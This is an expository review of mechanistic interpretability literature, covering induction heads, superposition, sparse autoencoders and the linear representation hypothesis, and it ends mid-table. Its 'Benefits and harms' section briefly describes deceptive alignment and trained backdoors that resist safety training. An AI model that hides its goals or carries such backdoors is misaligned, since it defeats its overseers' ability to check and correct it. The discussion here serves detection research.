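# Surveys, primers and open-problem papers in mechanistic interpretability

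## What is being surveyed, and the reviews that came first

Mechanistic interpretability (MI) is the study of the internal computations by which a neural network produces its behaviour. Training produces these computations by adjusting millions or billions of numbers, the network's weights, until the outputs are good, so engineers can build a network without knowing how it turns an input into an output. MI researchers try to work that out afterwards, and they often compare the task to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. They disagree about where the field ends, and Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe distinguish four definitions of it in their account of its history.

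From 2024 on, researchers wrote several long reviews and primers on mechanistic interpretability, and a large group wrote a paper on its open problems. In 2026, new surveys revised the earlier ones. These texts share a small vocabulary, and one worked example, the induction circuit, is enough to introduce most of it.

### A circuit in a small language model

A language model takes a text and computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. In *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) give the example "Mr D urs ley was thin and bold. Mr D", in which the surname Dursley is split into three tokens. A small model predicts "urs" next. In English generally, "urs" is an unlikely continuation of "D", so the prediction must rely on the earlier part of the text. In *A Mathematical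 Framework for Transformer Circuits*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) identified the parts of a two-layer model that produce this kind of prediction.

Their explanation depends on the layout of the transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The model first looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. Each layer then adds to that vector. In the notation of Rai and colleagues,

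$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^l + f_i^l$$

where $h_i^l$ is the vector for token $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^l$ is what the layer's attention heads add and $f_i^l$ is what its feedforward block adds. This running vector is the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and every component reads from it and adds its result back. Information stays there unless a later component cancels it by adding the negative. After the last layer the model multiplies the final token's vector by an output matrix, which yields a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and it converts the scores into probabilities. The numbers that the network computes along the way are its activations. They change with every input, while the weights stay fixed after training.

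A feedforward block transforms each token's vector separately, while attention heads move information between tokens. For every token, a head computes three short vectors from the residual stream, called the query, key and value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of that token and the ones before it, and gives more weight to tokens whose keys match more closely. Researchers say the head "attends" to the tokens with high weight. The head then mixes the values in proportion to these weights and adds the result to the current token's stream. Each layer has several heads, which work independently and in parallel.

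The induction circuit needs two heads in different layers. The first, the previous token head, attends from each token to the one before it and copies information about that earlier token into the stream. The stream at "urs" then contains information about "D". The second head, the induction head, computes its keys from streams that already contain this information. At the final "D", its query matches the key at "urs" because "urs" followed an earlier "D". The head attends there, copies "urs" to the current position and raises its logit.

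A one-layer model cannot do this because it has no earlier head to leave the trace. Elhage and colleagues found that one-layer models without feedforward blocks rely on stored statistics of the form "if A appeared earlier and the current token is B, then C is more likely". The two-layer mechanism works for any A and B. They tested this by running the two-layer model on random tokens repeated three times, where knowledge of English doesn't help, and the induction heads still attended to the right places.

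In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) tested whether the finding from a very small model, with two layers and no feedforward blocks, carries over to realistic ones. They defined an induction head as one that, on a repeated random sequence, attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and raises the logit of that following token. They then followed 34 transformers through training and switched off individual heads more than 50,000 times. Early in training, every model with more than one layer went through a short phase in which induction heads formed and the model became much better at using long contexts. They measured this improvement by how much lower the prediction error was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. When they changed the architecture so that induction heads could form at a different time, the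 timing of the improvement changed too.

From this they argued that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, which is a model's improvement at prediction as it receives more text. They counted looser versions of these heads, which match similar tokens as well as identical ones. They call the evidence strong and causal for small models without feedforward blocks, because removing the heads removes much of the ability, but medium and correlational for large models. This difference matters when reading the later reviews, because many of the field's clearest results come from small models.

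### Features, circuits and universality

The two heads and the connection between them form a circuit, the part of a network's computational graph that carries out a particular behaviour. A feature is a property or concept that the network represents internally, such as "the previous token was D" in this example. A probe is a classifier trained to read a chosen property from the activations, such as the previous token from the stream at "urs". In activation patching, researchers run the network, replace one activation with its counterpart from a run on a different text, and measure how much the output changes.

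Much of this vocabulary comes from work on images. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, all then at OpenAI, spent thousands of hours studying individual neurons in vision models. Their paper, *Zoom In* (2020), takes most of its examples from an image classifier called InceptionV1. In it they make three claims, which they call speculative, and compare them with three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839, the third of which turned out to be badly wrong.

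Their first claim is that features are the fundamental units of neural networks and correspond to directions, meaning weighted combinations of the neurons in a layer, though often a single neuron is enough to represent a feature. Their best-supported example is a family of neurons that detect curves at different orientations. When they generated images to excite one of these neurons as much as possible, they got curves. When they rotated a curve in a photograph, one neuron gradually stopped firing and the neuron for the next orientation became active. They could also read a method for detecting curves off the weights, and when they set weights by hand to follow that method, the result behaved much like the original. This last test is demanding because a mistaken account of the mechanism would be unlikely to pass it.

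The second claim is that weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can study just as rigorously. One neuron in InceptionV1 detects cars by combining window detectors at the top of its field with wheel detectors at the bottom. In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues called this superposition, and suggested that it lets a network hold more features than it has neurons, as long as features that share neurons, such as cars and dogs, rarely appear together. Superposition also produces polysemantic neurons, such as one that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. These neurons are a serious obstacle to studying circuits, because if a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five, a single weight stands for 25 possible connections. Sparse autoencoders, which the later reviews discuss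 at length, are an attempt to separate these mixed features.

The third claim, universality, is that similar features and circuits form in different networks and on different tasks. The group had found curve detectors in four well-known vision models, but called its evidence "anecdotal". It thought circuits research could continue even if the claim was false, but researchers would then have to start again with every model they care about, instead of using a catalogue made from one network to help with the next. Four years later, Rai and colleagues raised the same concern about language models, but still organised the field around features, circuits and universality as its three objects of study.

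### What a newcomer could read before 2024

The papers described so far are research reports, although they contain a good deal of explanation. Introductions for outsiders were harder to find. Bereska and Gavves (2024) complained in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* that the most accessible ones were "scattered in a blog or list format". Several of the items they list are by Neel Nanda, who had worked on the induction-head papers at Anthropic and then left. The host of the podcast AXRP described him in a 2023 interview as doing independent research and producing resources to help build the field.

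Besides lists of problems for beginners to try, those resources included *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*. Nanda meant it both as a reference to consult while reading papers and as an overview to read from start to finish. Beginners could learn a lot from it, though it presented one researcher's view. He gives examples and intuitions along with definitions. He calls "feature" a fuzzy, non-rigorous idea that examples convey best, and "circuit" fuzzy and poorly defined. On universality, he thinks that models with similar architectures, trained on similar data for similar tasks, may well converge on the same solutions. He doubts the bolder idea that a finite and manageable family of circuits underlies how networks learn in general.

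Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022) came closest to a conventional literature review with *Toward Transparent AI*. They covered more than 300 works on what they called "inner" interpretability, meaning methods for understanding the internal structures and representations of deep networks. They left out methods that treat the network as a black box or only trace an output back to parts of the input.

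Räuker and colleagues sorted the methods first by the part of the network that each helps to explain. To study weights, researchers can train a mask that covers as many weights as possible while the network keeps its performance on a subtask. The weights left uncovered are the ones the subtask needs. To study neurons, researchers can collect the inputs that excite a neuron most, or remove the neuron and see what gets worse. The third group covers subnetworks, including circuits. The fourth covers latent representations, the patterns of activation across a whole layer, which researchers study with probes among other tools. Within each group, Räuker and colleagues separated intrinsic methods, which make a network easier to interpret while it trains, from post hoc methods, which are applied after training. They also noted hazards, such as neurons that contribute nothing and so have nothing to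 explain.

Mechanistic interpretability (MI) is a small part of this picture. *A survey on over 300 works about interpretability*, the authors' LessWrong post summarizing the survey, points out that only one of its 21 subsections on methods deals with circuits, and argues that people in AI safety were giving circuits too much attention. The survey itself presents MI as an ambitious and potentially very valuable goal on which researchers had made limited progress, using small models, simple tasks and painstaking work by experts.

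They were harsher about interpretability research as a whole, calling the status quo "largely unproductive". They complained that researchers treat hypotheses as conclusions, for example by looking at the images that excite a neuron and deciding, without further tests, that it detects dogs. Probes invite a similar mistake, since a probe may read a property that the network never uses. Researchers also tend to show the circuit that came out well, and Räuker and colleagues wanted them to test their methods on tasks chosen at random or by an adversary, and to report the failures. They also objected to methods that had been tried only on tiny networks or that took experts many hours to apply. As a remedy, they favoured benchmarks in which one party plants a flaw in a network and a method earns credit if it helps a person find the flaw.

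These demands are fair and aren't specific to one family of methods. But the survey gave only brief guidance on how to analyse attention heads in a language model. It appeared a few months after the paper by Olsson and colleagues, and its one subsection on transformers had to cover years of work on attention.

### Why write a review at all

In *Research Debt* (2017), Olah and Carter gave an argument for writing reviews. They compared a research field to a mountain. Each generation leaves its results at the top, newcomers have to climb past everything already there, and people take the difficulty of the climb as a sign of progress. They thought much of this difficulty was debt, which builds up when researchers publish ideas without going back to digest them and explain them well.

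Their reasoning is partly arithmetic. Suppose an author spends effort $a$ on an explanation and each of $N$ readers spends effort $b$ understanding it. The total effort is roughly $a + bN$, so in a large field even a small saving for each reader justifies a lot of work by the author. Saving one second for each of 100,000 readers saves about 28 hours in total. When authors put too little effort into explaining their work, researchers can no longer keep up with one another, so they specialise and the field fragments.

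Nanda wrote that his glossary was meant to resolve some of this debt, and Bereska and Gavves cite the same essay as a reason for their review. There are signs that MI had such debt. Rai and colleagues report complaints that many MI studies are not new and that researchers overlook earlier literature or reinvent existing techniques, roughly as one would expect in a field that has split up in this way. Olah and Carter did not believe that a single textbook could clear the debt, because refining an idea until it is easy to grasp can take as much work as discovering it, and one author cannot do that for every idea in a field. By that standard, a review that only collects and restates results helps people find papers but leaves most of the debt in place.

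The texts from 2024 onwards also serve different purposes. A survey is meant to cover a literature and put it in order, as Räuker and colleagues' survey does. A primer can leave out most of the literature, provided that readers learn enough notation and method to follow current papers. Javier Ferrando and colleagues wrote a primer on transformer language models in 2024, which Rai and colleagues describe as organised by technique, with only a brief discussion of future research. Rai and colleagues' own review falls somewhere between the two. It has the breadth of a survey, but it is organised around research tasks and includes step-by-step workflows, with new doctoral students in mind.

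An open-problems paper is for people who work in the field or are about to join it, and is meant to influence what they do next. The main example is *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). Its more than two dozen authors include Nanda and Stephen Casper, one of the critics who wrote the 2022 survey.

The table below gives the particulars of the founding essay, the 2022 survey and three of the later texts.

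| Document | Date | Authors and institutions | Length and publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olah and colleagues | March 2020 | Six authors, all at OpenAI | Web essay in the online journal *Distill* |
| Räuker and colleagues | July 2022 | Four authors; Epoch and MIT among their institutions | 20 pages in the proceedings of the IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning, February 2023 |
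| Bereska and Gavves | 2024 | Two authors, University of Amsterdam | Review article with a parallel web version |
| Rai and colleagues | 2024 | Five authors; George Mason University, Salesforce Research, George Washington University, Purdue University | At least 35 pages, with an online collection of papers |
| Sharkey and colleagues | January 2025 | More than two dozen authors; Apollo Research, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, MIT, Northeastern University and others | *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, September 2025 |

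## Bereska and Gavves: a review written for AI safety

Bereska and Gavves published their review in April 2024 and later revised it to include newer work. They wrote it with AI safety in mind, which affects even how they define the field.

Bereska and Gavves sort interpretability research into four paradigms, and the Dursley example shows how these differ. Behavioural researchers treat the model as a black box, so they would change the surname earlier in the text and check whether the prediction changes too. Attributional researchers trace an output back to parts of the input, usually with gradients, and would hope to see a high score on the earlier "urs". Concept-based researchers work from the top down. They choose a concept, such as "this is a surname", and look for it in the activations. Mechanistic researchers work from the bottom up, starting with neurons, heads and weights, and would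 aim to identify the two heads of the induction circuit.

These boundaries are not firm. Probing is older than MI, and both concept-based and mechanistic researchers use it. Bereska and Gavves concede that the two uses differ in nuance. Since methods cannot mark off the field, they define it mainly by the goal of specifying a network's computation completely, perhaps as explicitly as pseudocode, and by the motive of AI safety. The goal at least gives a standard of success, although almost nobody has met it outside very small models. The motive is an odd criterion, because two groups could run the same experiment for different reasons and only one would be doing MI.

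### Two definitions of a feature

Bereska and Gavves treat features as the parts that full reverse engineering would break a network into. They distinguish concepts, which are categories in the world such as "tree" or "velocity", from features, which are whatever the network uses to represent them. They don't require features to be understandable to people, since a network may rely on patterns that mean nothing to us.

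Their main definition of a feature is a unit of representation that cannot be split into simpler independent factors. To make this precise, they borrow from *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024), which treats a feature as a function from some of the inputs to points in a space of one or more dimensions. The feature is reducible if some rotation and shift of that space splits it into parts $a$ and $b$ such that either the parts are statistically independent, so that $p(a,b) = p(a)\,p(b)$, or the points are a mixture of two cases that never occur together, one of which has fewer dimensions. Latitude and longitude could be independent parts, while dog breeds, with one direction for each breed, would be a mixture.

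The alternative definition is that features are what a network would give their own neurons if it had as many neurons as it wanted.

The definitions agree in easy cases. If one neuron responds to both cats and cars, both definitions count "cat" and "car" as two features. Days of the week are harder because some language models arrange them in a circle. No rotation splits a circle into independent parts, so the irreducibility definition counts it as one two-dimensional feature. A neuron outputs a single number, which cannot follow a circle all the way round without a jump. A network with unlimited neurons might therefore use two neurons, one for each coordinate, and neither would represent the whole feature. It might instead use seven neurons, one for each day, in which case the irreducibility definition would count seven features.

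The two definitions can also give different results for correlated properties. Being a capital city and having a large population are not independent, so they might count as one feature under the strict test, though a large enough network would probably give each its own neuron. Engels and colleagues found the strict test too demanding in practice and replaced it with two scores that measure how reducible a feature is. The unlimited-network definition has a different weakness because it depends on a network nobody has trained. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) used a version of it that they called "slightly circular", and they thought it was too early to commit to any definition.

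### Six hypotheses, two of them about universality

Bereska and Gavves set out six hypotheses. Superposition, features as directions and universality were already in *Zoom In*, but here universality comes in a weak and a strong form:

- **Superposition:** networks represent more features than they have neurons.
- **Linear representation:** features are directions in activation space.
- **Weak universality:** models trained on similar tasks reach solutions that follow common principles, but the particular features and circuits can differ.
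- **Strong universality:** the same core features and circuits appear in all models trained in similar ways.
- **Simulation:** a model trained hard enough to predict text will simulate the processes that produced the text.
- **Prediction orthogonality:** a model trained to predict can simulate agents with any goals and any level of skill.

The evidence on universality comes largely from *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023). It trained small networks to combine elements of mathematical groups, for example to add numbers modulo 113 or to combine two reorderings of five objects. The networks turned each element into a matrix, multiplied the matrices and scored every possible answer against the product. Most of these groups have several suitable families of matrices. Every network used this method, across seven groups and two architectures, but networks that differed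 only in their random starting weights often used different families, and even different numbers of families. This supports weak universality and counts against the strong form, at least for these tasks.

Bereska and Gavves also cite *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024), which compared five copies of GPT-2 trained from different random starts. Across 100 million tokens, only 1–5% of neurons consistently fired on the same inputs as a neuron in another copy. A later paper, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), reports that removing such neurons made the models' predictions significantly worse.

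However, a low match between neurons is weak evidence against shared features, because superposition would keep features from lining up with neurons anyway. In the small models studied in *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), the feature directions of two training runs matched only after a rotation. This supports part of strong universality but doesn't explain the group networks, where the features themselves differed.

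### Five features in two dimensions

Superposition can sound impossible, since two dimensions have room for only two perpendicular directions. The toy model of Elhage and colleagues, which Bereska and Gavves reproduce, shows how it works. The input $x$ is a list of feature values. Each value is zero with probability $S$, the sparsity, and otherwise falls anywhere between 0 and 1. The network compresses $x$ into a shorter vector $h$ and then tries to recover it:

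$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

Column $i$ of $W$ is the direction $W_i$ that stands for feature $i$. Multiplying by $W^\top$ measures how far $h$ points along each of these directions, $b$ adds an adjustable constant (a bias) to each result, and the ReLU function turns negative numbers into zero. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by the importance $a_i$ of each feature:

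$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_x \sum_i a_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

Elhage and colleagues gave the network five features and two dimensions. When the features were always active, it stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, as a pentagon.

The arithmetic of the pentagon is short. Take five vectors of length 1, spaced 72 degrees apart, and activate only feature 1, so that $x = (1,0,0,0,0)$ and $h = W_1$. Then $W^\top h$ contains the cosines of the angles between $W_1$ and each of the five directions:

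$$W^\top h = (1,\; 0.309,\; -0.809,\; -0.809,\; 0.309)$$

The neighbours of feature 1 now look 31% active although they are off. This is interference. ReLU removes the negative values at no cost, but it leaves the two values of 0.309. A bias of $-0.309$ on every feature removes those as well:

$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.691,\; 0,\; -1.118,\; -1.118,\; 0) = (0.691,\; 0,\; 0,\; 0,\; 0)$$

Only the correct feature remains, at 0.691 instead of 1. If all features are equally important, this is still an improvement, because the squared error falls from 0.191 to 0.095. Longer vectors with a matching bias could raise the output to 1, but any feature active at less than 0.309 would still disappear.

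As Olah and colleagues suggested, the scheme depends on features rarely being active together. If features 1 and 3 are both fully on, the same calculation gives $(0, 0.309, 0, 0, 0)$, so the output omits both and includes feature 2, which is off. At 90% sparsity, only about 8% of inputs have more than one active feature, and mistakes like this are rare enough to be worth the extra capacity. Without ReLU, negative interference would also count as an error, and storing more features than dimensions would never be worthwhile.

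Real networks have far more room than this, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. It is less clear whether their features form such tidy shapes. Elhage and colleagues suspected that the geometry was partly a quirk of their model, and the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) supports this: another training objective favours one large overlapping block over small polygons, and correlated features can form clusters and cycles. A polysemantic neuron does not prove superposition either, and Bereska and Gavves mention two other explanations. The features may be perpendicular to one another but not aligned with the neurons, or noise during training may push the network to spread each feature over several neurons as a backup.

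### Sparse autoencoders

If a network has packed many features into few dimensions, researchers can try to unpack them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that they train to do this:

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b), \qquad x' = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,h = \sum_i h_i f_i$$

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - x' \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \lVert h \rVert_1$$

Here, unlike before, $x$ is an activation vector from the model under study, and $h$ is longer than $x$. The encoder matrix $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ measures how strongly $x$ matches each candidate feature, and the bias and ReLU can set weak matches to zero, as in the pentagon. Each $f_i$ is a direction in the learned dictionary, and $h_i$ is how much of it the SAE uses. The decoder matrix $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ contains these directions and adds them in those amounts to rebuild the activation.

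The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the entries of $h$, none of which is negative, multiplied by a number $\alpha$ that sets how strongly the loss penalises active features. The pentagon shows why the SAE needs this second term. Because $W_1 = 1.618\,(W_2 + W_5)$, a dictionary of the five directions can rebuild the point $W_1$ perfectly from either the correct feature or its two neighbours. The second term favours the correct feature, which has a penalty of $\alpha$, compared with $3.24\alpha$ for the neighbours.

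The penalty also makes the SAE underestimate how strongly features are present, which researchers call shrinkage. Suppose one dictionary vector of length 1 is present with true strength $c$. The loss is then $(c-h)^2 + \alpha h$, which is smallest at $h = c - \alpha/2$. Bereska and Gavves describe an SAE variant that reduces shrinkage by deciding separately whether a feature is present and how strong it is.

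Researchers can't easily tell whether an SAE has found the right features, because nobody has a list of the true ones. To partly address this, they have tested SAEs on models trained on chess and Othello games, where many properties of the board are natural candidates for the true features. Bereska and Gavves were optimistic about SAEs in 2024, but later tests have made the case for them less clear.

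### Are features directions?

An SAE reconstructs activations from directions, so it depends on the linear representation hypothesis. A good structural argument for that hypothesis is that a layer can read a direction with one matrix multiplication, whereas a more complicated code would take several layers to read. Bereska and Gavves also point to arithmetic with word vectors (king minus man plus woman gives roughly queen), the success of simple probes, and experiments in which adding a vector to the activations changes a model's behaviour.

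A model trained on the board game Othello looked at first like a counterexample. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on 20 million random legal games, written as lists of moves. The training data included no boards or rules, but the model's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. The researchers then trained probes to predict from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes, which can only read directions, were wrong on at least 20% of squares, while non-linear probes were wrong on as few as 1.7%. This suggested that the model stored the state of the board in a non-linear form.

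Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained a linear probe on the same network to predict whether each square held the current player's disc, the opponent's disc or nothing, rather than the disc's colour. The probe was right up to 99.6% of the time. Ownership and colour carry the same information if you know whose turn it is. But a black disc is "mine" on one move and "yours" on the next, so a probe for colour has to combine ownership with the turn, which a linear probe cannot do.

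They then added the "mine" direction to the activations to flip a disc. The network's predicted moves then averaged 0.10 errors when judged by the legal moves on the altered board, compared with 2.72 without the edit and 0.12 with the earlier, more complicated editing method. The edit shows that the network uses the direction, which the probe alone could not show. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe of the same kind reached 99.5% accuracy and worked even on a one-layer network.

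The episode also shows that the hypothesis is hard to refute. When a linear probe fails, a defender can always say that the researchers chose the wrong features. Elhage and colleagues had already noted that whether a representation is linear depends on what one counts as a feature.

The circular weekdays and months are a better challenge. Engels and colleagues found them in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B by grouping SAE dictionary directions that point in similar ways. They gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B problems such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral solved 31 of the 49 weekday problems and 125 of the 144 month problems, and Llama solved 29 and 143. In early layers, moving the point on the circle to a different day or month and replacing the rest of the activation with its average shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer. GPT-2 also has the circles but could hardly do the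 problems, so a model can have them without being able to calculate with them.

Bereska and Gavves accept the circles as convincing proof that non-linear, multi-dimensional representations exist. "Non-linear" is a little strong, because each circle lies in a flat, low-dimensional part of activation space and is linear in that sense, as Engels and colleagues later clarified. The circles contradict the claim that every feature is a single direction.

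Another of their conclusions, which Bereska and Gavves repeat, is that the circles are the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks. This has held up less well. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied the closely related Llama-3.1-8B and found that it does not solve the problems by moving round the circle of months. To find the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. When they copied the internal result of "6+8=" into a question about months, the model usually answered February. They could read the circle for the answer reliably only several layers after the sum. The addition itself uses circular features, but with periods suited to ordinary numbers, such as 5 and 10. The result is therefore compatible with multi-dimensional features, but it contradicts the idea that the shape of a representation reveals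 the algorithm. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes how common such features are as an open question.

### Sorting the methods

Bereska and Gavves classify methods along four dimensions. Causal nature is whether a method only observes a network or also intervenes in it. Phase is whether researchers apply the method after training or earlier, a distinction Räuker and colleagues had also used. Locality ranges from single components to the whole network, and comprehensiveness ranges from partial insights to a full explanation. The table shows how they classify some of the main methods.

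| Method | Causal nature | Phase | Locality | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature visualisation (generating inputs that excite a neuron) | Observation | After training | Local | Partial |
| Probes | Observation | After training | Both | Both |
| Logit lens (applying the output layer to intermediate activations) | Observation | After training | Global | Partial |
| Sparse autoencoders | Observation | After training | Both | Comprehensive |
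| Activation patching | Intervention | After training | Local | Partial |
| Causal abstraction (testing whether a network matches a simpler causal model) | Intervention | After training | Global | Comprehensive |
| Intrinsic methods (building networks to be interpretable) | Not applicable | Before or during training | Global | Comprehensive |

Causal nature is the most useful of the four, because it determines what a result can prove. Phase does little to distinguish the methods, since nearly all of them belong in the same class. Rating SAEs as comprehensive is generous, because a full dictionary of a layer's features would still not explain how the network computes or uses them. Bereska and Gavves recommend combining methods, using observation to suggest a hypothesis and intervention to test it, as in the Othello work, where probing came before editing.

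### Benefits and harms

The argument for MI as a safety tool is strongest for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well so that it can pursue other goals later. Good behaviour is then no evidence of good goals, so someone has to look inside the model. Bereska and Gavves suggest that developers might also use MI to find and erase dangerous knowledge, see new abilities forming before they appear in behaviour, or find concrete evidence of risks that are so far theoretical. The most ambitious proposal is to find a model's internal representation of human values and make it the model's goal. If a text predictor can simulate agents with any goals, as the simulation and prediction orthogonality hypotheses suggest, researchers would also want to search it for the parts an agent needs, such as a planning procedure.

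They weigh these benefits against three kinds of harm. First, insight into how models work can help people build more powerful ones, and if interpretability research is automated, AI systems might use it to improve themselves. Second, the techniques can be misused. A method for removing private data could also be used for censorship, and knowledge of a model's weak points could help an attacker. Third, overestimating what the tools have shown can give people false confidence in a system, or lead them to put money into interpretability that other safety work needed more. Some of the researchers they cite respond to such risks by publishing selectively.

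In 2024 there were already examples to support the worry that MI could advance capabilities. Work on induction heads had inspired new architectures, and the logit lens had inspired ways to make models run faster. The benefits of MI were mostly still possibilities. Two years later, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still describes the assumption that mechanistic understanding makes systems safer as "largely untested".

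One partial test uses backdoors, hidden behaviours that researchers train a model to show in response to a particular trigger. Bereska and Gavves suggested using them to practise detecting deception. Barez and colleagues report that linear probes can predict almost perfectly whether such a backdoor will activate, although standard safety training failed to remove it. This is a success for inspecting a model's internals, but a backdoor usually changes behaviour abruptly, and Bereska and Gavves warned that real deception could develop gradually and, at first, entirely within the model.

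## Ferrando and colleagues: a technical primer on language models

Bereska and Gavves organised their review around AI safety, whereas Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues came to the subject from natural language processing (NLP), where researchers had been using probes since 2015. They intended *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (May 2024, later revised) as a concise technical introduction that covers NLP research and MI in a single notation. Earlier NLP surveys had mostly dealt with models like BERT, which process a whole text at once. The primer deals mainly with decoder-only transformers such as GPT, in which the computation at each token uses only that token and the ones before it.

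Ferrando and colleagues sort methods by what a researcher wants to know. Some methods localise behaviour by finding the input tokens or model components responsible for a prediction. Others decode information by finding out what an activation represents, for instance with probes, sparse autoencoders or the logit lens. The primer places MI under localisation, as the subfield that reverse-engineers networks by analysing circuits. This is a much narrower use of the term than that of Bereska and Gavves, who count sparse autoencoders among MI's central tools. The primer also defines features more narrowly, as properties of the input that people can interpret.

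### The output as a sum

Most of the primer's mathematics follows from the fact that components only ever add to the residual stream. Because matrix multiplication distributes over addition, multiplying the final stream by the output matrix $W_U$ is the same as multiplying each addition by it separately:

$$f(x) = x_n^L W_U = x_n W_U + \sum_{l,h} \mathrm{Attn}^{l,h} W_U + \sum_{l} \mathrm{FFN}^{l}\, W_U$$

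where $x_n$ is the final token's embedding (the vector the model starts from), $x_n^L$ is its stream after the last layer $L$, and $l$ runs over layers and $h$ over the heads in each layer. Every component has its own set of logits, and the model's output is their sum. Each token $w$ in the vocabulary has a column $W_U[:,w]$, and multiplying a component's output by that column gives the component's direct logit attribution, its share of the score for $w$.

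A single logit has no absolute meaning, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Researchers therefore often attribute the difference between two tokens' logits, using one token's column minus the other's.

This example uses a model with one attention head, one feedforward block and a two-dimensional residual stream, and leaves out normalisation for now. The vector for "Paris" is (1, 1) and the vector for "Rome" is (1, −1), so subtracting "Rome" from "Paris" gives (0, 2).

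| Component | Output | Paris | Rome | Paris minus Rome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Attention head | (2, 1) | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Feedforward block | (−1, 3) | 2 | −4 | 6 |
| Sum | (2, 4) | 6 | −2 | 8 |

The head adds more to the Paris logit than the feedforward block does, but the feedforward block adds three times as much as the head to the gap between the Paris and Rome logits, mainly by lowering the Rome logit. Which component looks more important therefore depends on whether you measure the Paris logit alone or the gap.

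The same method works on smaller parts of the model. A feedforward block's output is a sum over its neurons, and an attention head's output is a sum over the tokens it attends to, so a researcher can calculate how much a head contributed by attending to a particular token.

Real models also normalise the stream, dividing it by a measure of its size before they compute the logits. The decomposition then holds only if one treats the divisor as a constant. This is usually a reasonable approximation, but some components affect the logits by changing the divisor. Ferrando and colleagues describe "entropy neurons", which write in directions that $W_U$ maps to almost zero. Their direct attribution is therefore close to zero, but they change the size of the stream, and so the divisor, which makes the model more or less confident.

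In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, a layer tends to undo part of what the previous layer wrote. The sum is still exact, but a large term in it may be mostly cancelled by the next. They did not find this in the older GPT-2, the source of many of the primer's circuits.

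### Paths through the model

The primer also rewrites attention so that each head has two matrices with separate jobs:

$$\mathrm{Attn}(X_{\le i}) = \sum_{j \le i} a_{i,j}\, x_j W_{OV}, \qquad a_i = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{x_i W_{QK} X_{\le i}^\top}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

The head's query and key vectors have size $d_h$. The query-key matrix $W_{QK}$ determines the attention weights $a_{i,j}$, and so which positions the head attends to. The output-value matrix $W_{OV}$ determines what it copies from those positions. Researchers call these matrices the QK circuit and the OV circuit, although each belongs to a single head. In the Dursley example, the previous token head's OV circuit writes information about "D" into the residual stream at "urs", and the induction head's QK circuit uses that information to attend to "urs".

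We can read some of this off the weights without running the model. The product $W_E W_{OV} W_U$, where $W_E$ is the matrix of token embeddings, is a table that shows how much attending to each token would raise or lower the logit of every possible next token. In a head that copies, each token tends to raise its own logit.

Multiplying out the layers also splits the model into paths. For two attention layers with one head each, and leaving out the attention weights, the primer gets

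$$f(x) = xW_U + xW_{OV}^1W_U + xW_{OV}^2W_U + xW_{OV}^1W_{OV}^2W_U$$

The first term goes straight from the embedding to the output and mostly captures which tokens tend to follow which. The last term goes through both heads. The earlier head appears in two terms, but direct logit attribution counts only the one in which that head's output goes straight to the logits.

A head's indirect effect can be larger than its direct effect. Suppose that, in the Paris example, the feedforward block outputs (−1, 3) only because it receives the head's output, and would otherwise output (0, 0). The head's direct effect on the logit difference is 2 and its indirect effect through the feedforward block is 6, so removing the head would lower the logit difference by 8.

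Activation patching measures the total effect, since the model recomputes everything after the patch. To separate the parts, researchers use edge patching. Each component's input is a sum of earlier outputs, so researchers can replace one term in the sum for one receiving component without changing the others. Patching only the edge from the head to the output would show the effect of 2, and patching only the edge from the head to the feedforward block would show the effect of 6. Path patching extends this to several edges at once.

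### A catalogue of mechanisms

The longest part of the primer lists what researchers had found inside transformers. Besides the previous token and induction heads, it includes these:

| Where | Mechanism | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Duplicate token heads | Attend to earlier occurrences of the current token |
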